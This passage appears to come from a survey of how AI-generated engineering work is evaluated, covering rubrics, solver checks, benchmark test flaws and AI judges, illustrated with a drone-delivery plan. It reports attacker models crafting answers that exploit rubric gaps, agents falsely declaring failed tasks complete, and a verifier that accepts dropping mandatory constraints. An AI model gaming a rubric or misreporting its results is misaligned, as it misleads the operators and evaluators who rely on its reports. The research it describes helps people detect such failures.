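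- **Non-overlapping.** Two items should not give credit for the same property. If one item rewards short routes and another rewards low flying time, a plan with short routes collects most of its credit twice.

Rubric items also differ in whether they reward merits or penalise faults. For example, one item might award points for giving a noise level for every route, while another deducts ten points for any noise level without a source. If a rubric only rewards merits, adding material to a plan can gain points but rarely lose them, so a long plan that mentions everything does well even if much of it is false. Yang and colleagues give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives this answer full marks. Penalties can catch such errors, but only if the rubric's writer foresaw them or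 included a general item such as "any factual error".

Evaluators can estimate how complete a rubric is by comparing its results with people's own verdicts. Shankar and colleagues use two measures, coverage and the false failure rate. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that fail the checks, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that fail them. Suppose residents judge 20 draft plans and find eight unacceptable. If six of those eight fail the checks, coverage is 75%. If three of the twelve acceptable plans also fail, the false failure rate is 25%. Both figures depend on which plans people judged. If none of the 20 drafts included night flights, a rubric could have perfect coverage and still omit the residents' main concern.

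Even a complete rubric is of little use if the model applying it doesn't follow its wording. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reversing a criterion's meaning reversed the model's verdict in fewer than a third of cases.

### What a total score can hide

*Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) examines how existing tests score tasks that have many acceptable answers. Its first case study covers tests of whether models can follow complicated instructions. One of these tests, IFEval, uses only rules that a program can check. One sample task is to write a story told by a man, with some conversation and no more than two uses of the letter "i". The program checks only the letter count, so an answer consisting of a single letter passes.

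Zhou and Shbita then scored an imaginary model that answers every request with "AAA". It got 17.55, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model. A model can therefore earn part of its IFEval score without understanding the request. This doesn't make high scores meaningless, since "AAA" scores far below them.

Tests that use an AI judge can assess content, but they also had problems. On ComplexBench, scores for identical outputs varied by up to 2% when the same judge was rerun with a different random seed, and by 2–4% between the English and Chinese versions. In one of its tasks, the model must discuss Chinese classics if the user asks about them, and otherwise reply that it is still learning about the question. If a model gives the second reply to a question about a classic, nobody can tell from the score whether it lacked the knowledge or misread the instruction, which someone trying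 to improve the model would need to know.

The second case study concerns diagrams of how the parts of a software system exchange messages, written in a notation called Mermaid. One description can lead to several valid diagrams. Two AI judges scored the diagrams on separate criteria, including syntax, logic and completeness, and the overall score averaged the judges' scores with equal weight for each criterion. A change to the prompt raised the logic scores of two small models, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct from 67.71 to 80.58 and Granite 3.3-8B-Instruct from 58.90 to 73.90, but their overall scores fell. Zhou and Shbita suggest that the diagrams became more logical but less complete, a difference that the overall score alone would not show.

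They recommend reporting a separate score for each criterion, using rules wherever a rule can settle the matter, and leaving narrow questions of meaning to an AI judge. For example, a program can check whether a Mermaid diagram has valid syntax. In the drone case, a program can add up the noise on each route, and an AI judge can consider whether the plan explains its choice of routes to the residents. Two case studies are too few to show that separate scores always help. But keeping them preserves information that a total loses, and an evaluator can still calculate the total from them.

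### Attacking rubrics written by models

Suppose the operator asks an AI system what percentage of residents will accept night flights, and supplies documents that contain no survey. The only honest answer is that the documents do not show this. A rubric that gives points for "a clear percentage" would score an invented number higher than that answer.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested how often models write rubrics with this fault. They built 169 tasks in which the evidence cannot support the conclusion that the question demands, and 48 similar-looking tasks that do have answers. Each impossible task comes with a certificate, a hidden record of what an honest answer must acknowledge and what it may not claim. The test has four steps:

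1. A model reads the question and the evidence and writes a rubric. It does not see the certificate, and nothing in its instructions mentions that the task may be impossible.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score that answer and an honest one prepared in advance.
4. A checker, again Claude Opus 5, decides whether the attacker's answer violates the certificate.

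Qin and colleagues count a rubric as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest answer. One task was to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents reported no prevention trials. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave 20 of its 100 points for answering "0.0%" on prevention, although a lack of trials does not show that the drug has no effect. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100, while the honest answer, that the probability cannot be determined from the documents, scored 36.

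Qin and colleagues tested eleven models on 150 of the tasks, and on a harder set of 45 tasks chosen because they had already defeated at least two of three reference models. For three models, they also tried adding an instruction that the rubric should reward faithful handling of the evidence. The table gives the share of rubrics exploited for five of the eleven:

| Model writing the rubric | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks | 45 hard tasks, with added instruction |
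|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% | not tested |

The stronger models generally wrote rubrics that were harder to exploit, so later models may do better. The added instruction may have helped, but many rubrics could still be exploited. A crude rubric that only asked for decisive, well-cited answers was exploited on 64% of the hard tasks, a lower rate than for the rubrics written by seven of the eleven models. Qin and colleagues think specific rubric items may give the attacker a list of unsupported claims to make.

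When the researchers turned the certificates into rubrics, with an automatic zero for any unsupported claim, the attacker exploited none of the 45, so a good rubric for these tasks is possible. But the writer of a certificate already knows which conclusion the evidence cannot support, and the checker used the same certificates to decide what counted as a violation. The result is therefore not independent proof that the certificates were right.

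The percentages also depend heavily on the checker. On one fixed set of 45 rubrics and attacks, the exploited share was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5 as checker, 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other two checkers agreed with every violation that Opus found, so it is more certain that the fault exists than how often it occurs.

The percentages also do not describe ordinary use, because the attacker was trying to cheat. In a small trial without an attacker, a model that had not seen the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 tasks. For 13 tasks, at least one answer was honest, and the answer that scored highest on the rubric was honest every time. For the other five tasks, none of the answers was honest.

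### Repairing a rubric before anyone uses it

*Rubric Armor* improves a rubric by attacking it. Yang and colleagues find that rubrics can be exploited when a criterion is missing, like the missing limit on single loud passes, or underspecified, like a limit "at night" that doesn't specify the hours. In each round, an attacker model tries to write an answer that gets full marks but fails the task, and describes what is wrong with it. One model checks that the answer gets full marks, and another, which does not see the rubric, checks that the defect is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid items are intact. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

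Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers. One answer in each pair was known to be better, and a rubric received full credit for scoring it higher and half credit for a tie. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the task averaged 70.11%, those from the best competing method 73.97%, and the repaired ones 77.09%, which is still nearly a quarter short of full credit.

It helped to have the attacker write out the bad answer. When it only described possible defects, the average was 71.69%. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, averaging 4.66 items against 4.36 on one group of tests, so the gain came mostly from better items. The gain was smaller where the first draft was already good. On the same tests, rubrics by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 62.10% to 73.63%, but those by GLM-5.1 only from 85.40% to 86.29%.

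In the noise limit example, an attacker could propose a plan with three passes every hour through the night. If the task description mentions that residents want to sleep, the model checking the defect can justifiably call this plan a failure, and the repair model can add a limit on single passes. If the description mentions only the 45 dB average, the checker cannot call the plan defective, because its instructions forbid requirements that the task does not support. The method can therefore fix a rubric that falls short of the written task, but it cannot account for needs that nobody wrote down. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the checker's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

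### Criteria drift

People may not know exactly what they want until they see some results, so stakeholders' aims may not be settled when the rubric is written. Shankar and colleagues noticed this in 2024 when they gave nine software developers a tool for building automatic checks of a language model's output. The sample task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift.

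Developers added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two developers began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Others had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike", a question that had not occurred to them before. Some went back and changed earlier grades. One developer twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

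The study was small. Its sessions lasted about an hour, and the developers' criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because the developers were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs would keep arriving. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep raising questions about what a rule means.

Later work has designed tools to account for drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that helps users derive criteria from examples by looking for what outputs with the same score have in common and how they differ from outputs with other scores.

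*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) measured how stable expert judgments are by asking 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers were not told that one idea, written by a human, appeared both times. Its overall rating had moderate reliability (0.586, where 1 means perfect agreement). The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but this was not statistically significant, and the weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly either. The clearest finding is that individuals were inconsistent. The evidence that their standards moved in a common direction, as the title suggests, is weak.

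Between the two occasions, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the unchanged idea had gained more. After correction for each person's change, the difference was −0.16, with a margin of error that included both a modest real gain and a modest real loss.

Both studies suggest that a rubric fixed in advance is not a complete statement of what people want, but they do not show that anyone should be free to rewrite it. If the operator can change the criteria after seeing the plans, it can drop the noise limit when the cheapest plan exceeds it. Even an honest change can be hard to interpret. The developers who relaxed "all" to "most" may have understood their needs better, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could do. Nobody can tell which from the grades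 alone, so the person whose aim the criterion represents should have to agree to the change.

A reasonable compromise is to try a draft rubric on several plans, including some deliberately bad ones, before finalizing it for the real comparison. Anyone who changes it later should record why and who agreed, and regrade the earlier plans. Including one unchanged plan in every round, as Zhang and colleagues did with their repeated idea, helps show whether the plans have improved or the graders have become more generous.

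Residents also cannot judge a noise level from a planning document the way a developer can judge a list of names by reading it. Before the rubric is final, the operator could fly the proposed routes for a few nights and ask residents how they slept. If they then ask for a limit on the noise of a single flight, any plan that was accepted on its hourly average alone needs grading again.

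## Testing what can be calculated, simulated or run

Some criteria in a finished rubric take no judgment to apply. An evaluator can calculate whether a battery will take a drone to the clinic and back, and people who disagree about the value of quiet should still get the same answer. The evaluator should check mandatory constraints like this first, because a plan's other merits don't matter if the drone cannot complete its route. Checking them first can also spare residents months of consultation about a plan that a one-second calculation would rule out.

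The right check depends on the constraint. An evaluator can calculate how much energy a flight uses, simulate how noise spreads between buildings, or run the scheduling software on a day's orders to see whether it crashes. *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, uses simulators, solvers and rule-based checkers to provide evidence that a solution is feasible.

A language model can help set up the check, but a program should do the arithmetic. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) reports that models often propose allocations that resemble the best solution, but cannot reliably do exact arithmetic or enforce strict constraints. Even an allocation that looks sensible may be invalid if it slightly exceeds its budget. The stronger of two models handled larger problems, but it also failed as the problems grew.

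The whole check has four steps:

1. **Extract the data.** Find every relevant number in the problem, with its unit.
2. **State the constraints.** Write each mandatory condition as something a program can test, such as "energy used is at most energy available".
3. **Run the check.** Let a calculator, simulator or test program produce the result.
4. **Confirm that the check represents the real problem.** Ask what the calculation leaves out and whether it could change the verdict.

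Only the third step is mechanical. A mistake in any of the others can produce a precise answer to the wrong question.

### The battery check, step by step

The drone in EngiBench's Level 2 problem spends a tenth of an hour on each half of its flight, drawing 216 watts uphill and 180 watts on the level, so it uses:

216 × 0.1 + 180 × 0.1 = 39.6 watt-hours (Wh)

The battery holds 88.8 Wh. Whether that is enough depends on the constraint:

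| Constraint | Energy needed | Energy available | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the clinic | 39.6 Wh | 88.8 Wh | Pass |
| Reach the clinic and return | 79.2 Wh | 88.8 Wh | Pass |
| Return with 20% of the battery unused | 79.2 Wh | 71.0 Wh | Fail |

The verdict changes because the constraint does, so even a verdict that a computer can calculate depends on what somebody specified.

The table assumes that the flight home uses as much energy as the flight out. The verdicts are the same under the earlier assumption that the drone needs only level-flight power on the way home. Trying a second assumption is useful because it shows whether the verdicts depend on the first.

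Wind matters more. Suppose the 30 km/h given in the problem is the drone's airspeed, and it flies out against a steady 10 km/h wind. Its ground speed is then 20 km/h, so the outward flight takes 50% longer than in calm air and uses 59.4 Wh. On the way home, the tailwind raises its ground speed to 40 km/h, and it uses 29.7 Wh. The total is 89.1 Wh, slightly more than the battery holds even without a reserve. The tailwind does not make up for the headwind because the drone spends twice as long flying against the wind as with it. A check that assumed calm air would have passed a drone that cannot get home in this wind, even though the clinic wants medicines delivered in bad weather.

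### Programs that solve a different problem

Larger plans need a solver, which is software that searches for the best plan that satisfies a set of constraints. Somebody first has to translate the written problem into mathematics, and language models increasingly do this. *SemOPT* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of translation error. A syntactic error is visible because the program crashes or the solver finds no feasible solution. After a semantic error, the program runs and returns a number, but its mathematics does not match the problem.

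*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) analyses such failures by comparing the solutions a program allows with those the real problem allows. A program that omits the return leg allows too many plans, so its best plan may be one that no drone can fly. A program that is too strict may miss the best plan or wrongly report that no plan exists. For example, a 100 Wh battery leaves 80 Wh after a 20% reserve, which is just enough for the 79.2 Wh round trip. If the program then deducts 20% again, it has only 64 Wh and finds no solution.

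Recent models still make these mistakes. *FrontierOR* (2026) sorted the errors in solver programs by type. The largest category for Claude Opus 4.6 was wrongly specified constraints, such as missing capacity limits, at 39.1%. For Claude Fable 5, it was ordinary implementation errors, at 32.0%.

The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites a more extreme result from the ReLoop project. On problems that combine several components, 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's attempts gave a feasible result in the solver, but only 0.5% formulated the problem correctly. The survey reports that the usual remedy, sending the solver's error messages back to the model, addresses only the 21–31% of failures that are pure coding errors, because a program that solves the wrong problem produces no error message.

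ReLoop looks for missing constraints by changing a number in a constraint and checking whether the result changes. In the drone case, an evaluator could raise the required reserve from 20% to 90%. No drone could then make the trip, so if the program still returns the same routes, it isn't enforcing the reserve. The change has to be large because a small one may not affect the result when the plan already meets the constraint easily. With this technique, the share of correct formulations by a Claude Opus model rose from 22.6% to 31.1%. The technique cannot test a constraint that nobody has listed.

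### EngiAgent: numerical answers and feasible ones

Some of the researchers behind EngiBench have since measured how often AI systems produce engineering solutions that someone could carry out. In *EngiAgent*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 53 problems from peer-reviewed papers as tasks that include all the necessary data. Of these, 21 concern markets (such as bidding to sell electricity), 12 concern scheduling, 10 concern planning, and 10 concern the control of autonomous systems such as drone swarms.

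Experts listed the mandatory constraints for each task. A solution was feasible only if it kept to the data in the problem and met every constraint. Programs checked the numbers and constraints, and human experts confirmed the result. Zhou and colleagues describe four common ways to fail, illustrated here with the drone service:

- **Vague modelling.** The plan promises "adaptive multi-objective routing" but never defines a variable or an equation.
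- **Altered data.** The plan works because it assumes a 120 Wh battery when the operator has one of 88.8 Wh.
- **Broken physical laws.** The drone lands with more energy than it could have left.
- **Excessive constraints.** The plan adds restrictions that nobody asked for, until no route is possible.

EngiAgent compares a system of the same name with simple prompting and with three systems designed for other work, including DS-Agent, built for data science, and MM-Agent, built for mathematical modelling. The table gives the results for two of the three language models tested. The last column is the average score out of 10 for the quality of the modelling and reasoning, not the feasibility of the result.

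| System and language model | Gave a numerical answer | Gave a feasible answer | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Agent, GPT-4o | 62.26% | 5.66% | 5.10 |
| MM-Agent, GPT-4o | 13.21% | 7.55% | 7.14 |
| EngiAgent, GPT-4o | 66.04% | 64.15% | 7.72 |
| DS-Agent, DeepSeek-V3 | 77.36% | 28.30% | 6.76 |
| MM-Agent, DeepSeek-V3 | 11.32% | 5.66% | 8.12 |
| EngiAgent, DeepSeek-V3 | 79.25% | 75.47% | 7.24 |

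DS-Agent, using GPT-4o, gave numerical answers to 33 of the 53 problems, but only three of its solutions were feasible. Counting every numerical answer as a success would have overstated its success rate elevenfold.

EngiAgent divides the work among five agents, which analyse the problem, write the mathematical model, verify it, run the solver and evaluate the result. When something fails, a coordinator sends the work back to the agent best placed to fix it. With GPT-4o, replacing the coordinator with a fixed order of steps reduced the share of feasible solutions from 64.15% to 47.17%. The comparison with other systems is less informative, because the same team built EngiAgent and the benchmark, and the other systems were not designed for engineering. The language models are also old, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

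The quality scores are more relevant to whether an AI system can judge solutions. With DeepSeek-V3, MM-Agent had the highest average score of any system, almost a point above EngiAgent, but it produced feasible solutions to three problems while EngiAgent did so for 40. Zhou and colleagues found that text-based scores for feasible and infeasible solutions overlapped substantially. A solution could break conservation of energy or exceed a device's capacity and still score well because it was well written and seemed logical. They conclude that evaluators have to check feasibility separately.

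The experts sometimes disagreed about feasibility too. Two of them labelled each of the 53 problems, and they initially disagreed on four. One of the four involved a storage battery that buys and sells electricity over eight hours. One expert thought that a solution should not be allowed to run the battery down by the end. With help from a more senior expert, they decided that this was a preference about how to run the system, since neither physics nor the problem statement required it. Similarly, physics allows a drone to land with an empty battery, so the drone's 20% reserve is mandatory only if somebody with the authority to set safety rules requires it.

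An automatic checker can also relax a constraint without anyone's approval. EngiAgent's verifier is supposed to stop other agents from arbitrarily deleting fundamental constraints. However, its published instructions are to pass a program unless the errors are catastrophic, and to accept the removal of strict constraints as a reasonable compromise when the solver has found no solution. The instructions become more lenient after more than five consecutive failures. Experts confirmed the feasibility rates separately, so this leniency did not inflate them. In ordinary use, though, a system with such instructions could respond to the failed battery check by dropping the reserve. The operator would then receive a plan that passes the check without the reserve, instead of the more useful answer that the battery is too small.

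### Newer models in engineering software

More recent benchmarks also put feasibility first. Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *EngiWorld*, tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 306 tasks in professional engineering software. In tasks that involve improving a design, such as making a part lighter, a program first tests every constraint. If any of them fails, the score is zero:

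score = F × q

Here F is 1 if the design meets every constraint and 0 otherwise, and q is the quality of the design, from 0 to 1. Of 231 runs on these tasks, 169 (73%) scored zero, 53 received partial credit and 9 received full marks. The zeros include runs in which the agent ran out of time, as well as finished designs that broke a constraint.

Claude Opus 5 scored highest across all tasks, with 44.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second. When either model failed, it had usually declared the task finished. This happened in 74% of Opus 5's failures and 87% of Sol's. One agent reported that it had met all the requirements, although a mounting hole in its design did not match the original circuit board. The checking program found the fault by taking measurements from the design file. Gao and colleagues had tested the checking programs on reference solutions, other valid solutions and deliberately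 flawed ones.

*SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's work can look much better when an evaluator checks only that it runs. Agents had to build 101 working models in Simulink, a program engineers use to simulate systems such as engines, batteries and aircraft. The best-scoring agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in the Claude Code software, delivered a file in 94.72% of runs. The file ran in 86.47%, and in 76.90% it also had the required parts and connections and produced valid evidence for scoring. The simulations then tested how these models behaved under changing loads, faults, startup and recovery. The agent scored 42.86 out of 100 overall, compared with 96.01 for the reference models.

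In this study, a design's resemblance to a known good one was only weak evidence that it would score well. Experts sorted 95 of the agent's models by how closely their structure resembled the reference. The 39 closest matches had a somewhat higher average score, but seven of them scored zero. Half of the 24 highest-scoring models were only partly similar to the reference or quite different from it.

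The simulation scores agreed closely with expert opinion. Two experts rated 30 models without seeing the scores, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the scores, where 1 means an identical ranking. But of the agent's 31 models that scored at least 70, experts found eight with severely disordered diagrams. Simulation can't detect this problem because the layout of a diagram doesn't affect how the model runs, but a disordered diagram would make the model harder for the next engineer to change.

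### Tests that reject correct work

Software is good for studying how reliable tests are, because researchers can compare thousands of test results with the opinions of people who read the code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 problems from public software projects written in Python. The model receives the code and a description of a fault, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The patch succeeds if the changed software passes tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests check the repair, and others check that the rest of the software still works.

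The benchmark was already a second attempt. In 2024, software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version, with three people looking at each one, to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many faults had survived this review. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems, of two main kinds:

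- **Tests that are too narrow (35.5%)** insist on one way of solving the problem. In one case, the tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the description. A patch that fixed the fault without creating a function of that name failed.
- **Tests that are too wide (18.8%)** check for things that the description did not request. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. Models often repaired the fault they had been told about and failed because of the other two.

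The remaining 5.1% had other flaws. In the drone case, a test would be too narrow if it required four landing sites when a good plan could work with three. It would be too wide if it required deliveries to a second clinic that the operator had never mentioned.

OpenAI selected problems that its model often failed, and faulty tests are a common reason for failure, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. OpenAI also has an interest in finding explanations for its models' failures, but the problems are public, so others can check its examples. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

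A model can pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer during training, in which case the pass reflects its memory more than its skill. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly mention. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

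OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best models' pass rate on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that the company has since audited those problems for similar flaws.

### Tests that accept work people would refuse

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the opposite error in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave 18 real tasks from two large public software projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the projects' official code.

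One of the four passing patches did not do its main job correctly. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a passing patch, about a third of the time the original developers took to do such tasks from scratch. These are rough estimates by people who did not maintain the projects, and both projects have unusually high standards.

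METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), covers 296 patches by five AI models for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge a patch.) METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged only 68% of them. One maintainer's refusal is therefore weak evidence that a patch is bad. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so an acceptance rate of 34% became a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, and the maintainers would have refused about half of the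 patches that passed the tests.

Some refusals were about style, for example because the code was too long or ignored the project's conventions. In other cases, the patch damaged another part of the software or did not solve the problem, which are failures the tests existed to catch. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after comments. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR does not claim that the gap reflects a lasting limit on what models can do.

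The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one of 27 problems. This is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two figures describe different samples. OpenAI examined the problems most likely to have faulty tests. METR's sample was small and not random, and it came from only three of the benchmark's twelve projects.

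Some of the maintainers' complaints can become new tests. For example, a program can check how code is formatted and whether each function has documentation. But METR gives documentation quality as an example of something that is hard to test automatically. Similarly, a program can confirm that the drone plan includes a notice to residents, but somebody has to read the notice to find out whether it tells residents when the drones will fly over their homes.

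## Using an AI judge for what cannot be calculated

Somebody has to read many parts of the drone plan, including the notice to residents. No program can calculate whether the plan explains its choice of routes well or gives good reasons for accepting more noise for lower costs. Engineers usually ask experts such questions, but experts' time is expensive. *AI Judges in Design* (Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an expert would charge about $833 to rate 1,000 design sketches. The cost would be about $180 if the expert rated only nine and OpenAI's o1 model rated the rest using those nine ratings as examples.

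The saving is worthwhile only if the model's ratings can replace the expert's. A language model will rate almost anything and give a plausible reason for its rating, so evaluators have to check separately how far they can trust it.

### How an AI judge reaches a score

Suppose that the operator wants to know how clearly the notice explains when drones will pass people's homes, on a scale from 1 to 6. A typical procedure has four steps:

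1. **Write the prompt.** The evaluator gives the model the notice, the criterion and the scale, often as part of a longer rubric.
2. **Add examples.** The prompt can include other notices with the ratings that experts gave them. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the standard from the prompt and nobody retrains it.
3. **Ask for reasons, then a score.** Edwards and colleagues had their judges describe each design and justify a rating before giving the number.
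4. **Repeat.** Scores can change from one run to the next, or with different examples, so the evaluator runs the judge several times or uses more than one model.

In small trials with 50 sketches, Edwards and colleagues found that nine examples worked best, and that 15 or 20 were no better.

The evaluator can show the judge two notices and ask which is clearer, instead of asking for a score. This avoids arguments about what a score of 4 means, but the clearer notice may still be too confusing to send out. It also takes more work, since ten notices make 45 pairs to compare.

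### Biases

A judge may respond to features of the work unrelated to its quality. Edwards and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which strong models such as GPT-4 agreed with people about chatbot answers around 80% of the time. Known problems included preferring whichever answer comes first (position bias) and preferring longer answers (length bias). A judge may also prefer writing in the style of its own model.

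An evaluator can test for each of these biases:

- **Position.** Show the judge every pair in both orders. If swapping the order reverses 20 of 100 verdicts, those 20 should count as ties.
- **Length.** Add paragraphs that repeat what the plan already contains. The score should not rise.
- **Own style.** Have people grade the same answers, and check whether the judge is more generous than they are to answers from its own model.

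EngiBench allows a rough version of the last test, because its two AI judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also among the 16 models it evaluated. On the open-ended problems in their original wording, the AI judges gave GPT-4.1's answers an average of 7.05 out of 10, while human graders gave them 7.21. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages were 6.00 and 6.06. The AI judges were slightly stricter than the human graders with both models, as they were on average across all 16. The published figures show no sign of favouritism, but they average the two judges' scores, so if one judge favoured its own answers, only half of the effect would show.

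In 2026, Edwards and colleagues measured a different bias by comparing how generous AI judges and experts are. In one run, GPT-4o rated the creativity of milk frother designs from 1 to 6. Without examples, its ratings averaged 1.88 points higher than one expert's and 1.68 higher than the other's. When the prompt included nine rated examples and a text description of the sketch, the differences fell to 0.56 and 0.35.

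However, the examples barely helped GPT-4o tell which designs were more creative. Rank correlation measures whether two raters put designs in the same order, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. GPT-4o's rank correlation with the two experts was 0.11 and 0.18 without examples, and 0.10 and 0.19 with them. GPT-4o seems to have learned from the examples how high the experts' ratings usually were, but not what made the experts rate one design as more creative than another.

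Generous scoring does little harm when an evaluator only wants to rank designs, but it matters when any design above a fixed score is accepted. Subtracting the same amount from every score would not correct it, because a judge can be generous about some qualities and strict about others. A judge based on OpenAI's o3 model gave higher scores than both experts for creativity and usefulness, but lower scores than both for uniqueness. Edwards and colleagues suggest that a kind of flattery may raise scores for subjective, positive qualities. They also cite small studies with opposite results: AI reviewers rejected fewer of 22 manuscripts than people did, while AI graders marked 30 student essays more harshly than people did.

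### Comparing a judge with experts

Validating a judge is simple when there is an answer key. For EngiBench's easier levels, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash only had to decide whether an answer matched the correct one. People checked 300 of these decisions and found GPT-4.1 right 98.67% of the time and Gemini 98.33%.

Open-ended work has no answer key, so researchers compare the judge's decisions with those of experts. Experts also disagree with each other, so no judge can agree with all of them. A fairer test is whether the judge agrees with an expert about as often as another expert does. OpenAI made this comparison for the experimental automated grader of *GDPval* (2025), its test of AI systems on work from 44 occupations. The grader predicts which of two pieces of work an expert would prefer. It agreed with experts about 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other about 71% of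 the time.

Edwards and colleagues used nine tests because a single agreement figure leaves out a lot. They built five AI judges, three using GPT-4o with different inputs and two using the reasoning models o1 and o3. Their main sample was 934 sketches of milk frothers, which two experts and three trained novices had rated from 1 to 6 on four qualities. They drew examples from 50 sketches on which the experts agreed and tested the judges on about 875 of the others. Each judge rated the sketches in three runs, and the four that received examples got a new set for each run.

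The nine tests cover:

- agreement on individual ratings, measured in two ways;
- the typical size of a disagreement;
- the average difference between two raters, and how widely the differences vary;
- rank correlation;
- overlap between the designs each rater puts at the top;
- whether there is a statistically significant difference between the ratings;
- whether the average difference is small enough to ignore.

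For most tests, a judge passed if its result was no more than 20% worse than the result of comparing the two experts with each other. For example, the experts' creativity ratings differed by 1.26 points on average, so a judge passed with a difference of up to 1.51. The table shows the average number of the nine tests that the o3 judge passed over the three runs, and the range for the novices.

| Quality | o3 judge, against Expert 1 | Novices, against Expert 1 | o3 judge, against Expert 2 | Novices, against Expert 2 |
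|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 4.0 | 3.0–4.0 | 7.0 | 4.0–5.0 |
| Uniqueness | 7.7 | 5.0–9.0 | 7.0 | 3.0–9.0 |
| Drawing quality | 4.3 | 2.0–5.0 | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| Usefulness | 3.7 | 1.0–3.3 | 1.7 | 1.0–2.0 |

Edwards and colleagues conclude that AI judges can replace trained novices and that, on some measures, they agree with experts at least as closely as experts agree with each other. The table supports the comparison with novices fairly well. In the first run, the o3 judge's creativity ratings also differed from Expert 2's by 1.08 points on average, compared with 1.26 between the experts.

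But the experts hardly agreed about creativity. Their weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that treats near misses as partial agreement, was only 0.24, so a judge that does as well as this has met a low standard. The experts agreed most about usefulness, and the AI judges and novices did worst on it, partly because closer agreement between experts makes the tests harder to pass. Edwards and colleagues also suggest that experts judge usefulness by rules of thumb that a few examples do not convey. For an engineering problem, the poor result on usefulness matters more than the encouraging one on creativity, because usefulness is closer to whether a design solves the problem.

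The models are now old, and the designs were early sketches that nobody had to build. Newer judges may do better, but their ratings of each quality would still need this kind of comparison.

### What an equivalence test can miss

If a study finds no significant difference between a judge and an expert, it may simply have looked at too few designs. An equivalence test avoids this problem by requiring evidence that the difference is small. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, and the judge passes only if the data rule out an average difference as large as the margin in either direction. Edwards and colleagues chose one point on the six-point scale:

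−1 < average of (expert's rating − judge's rating) < 1

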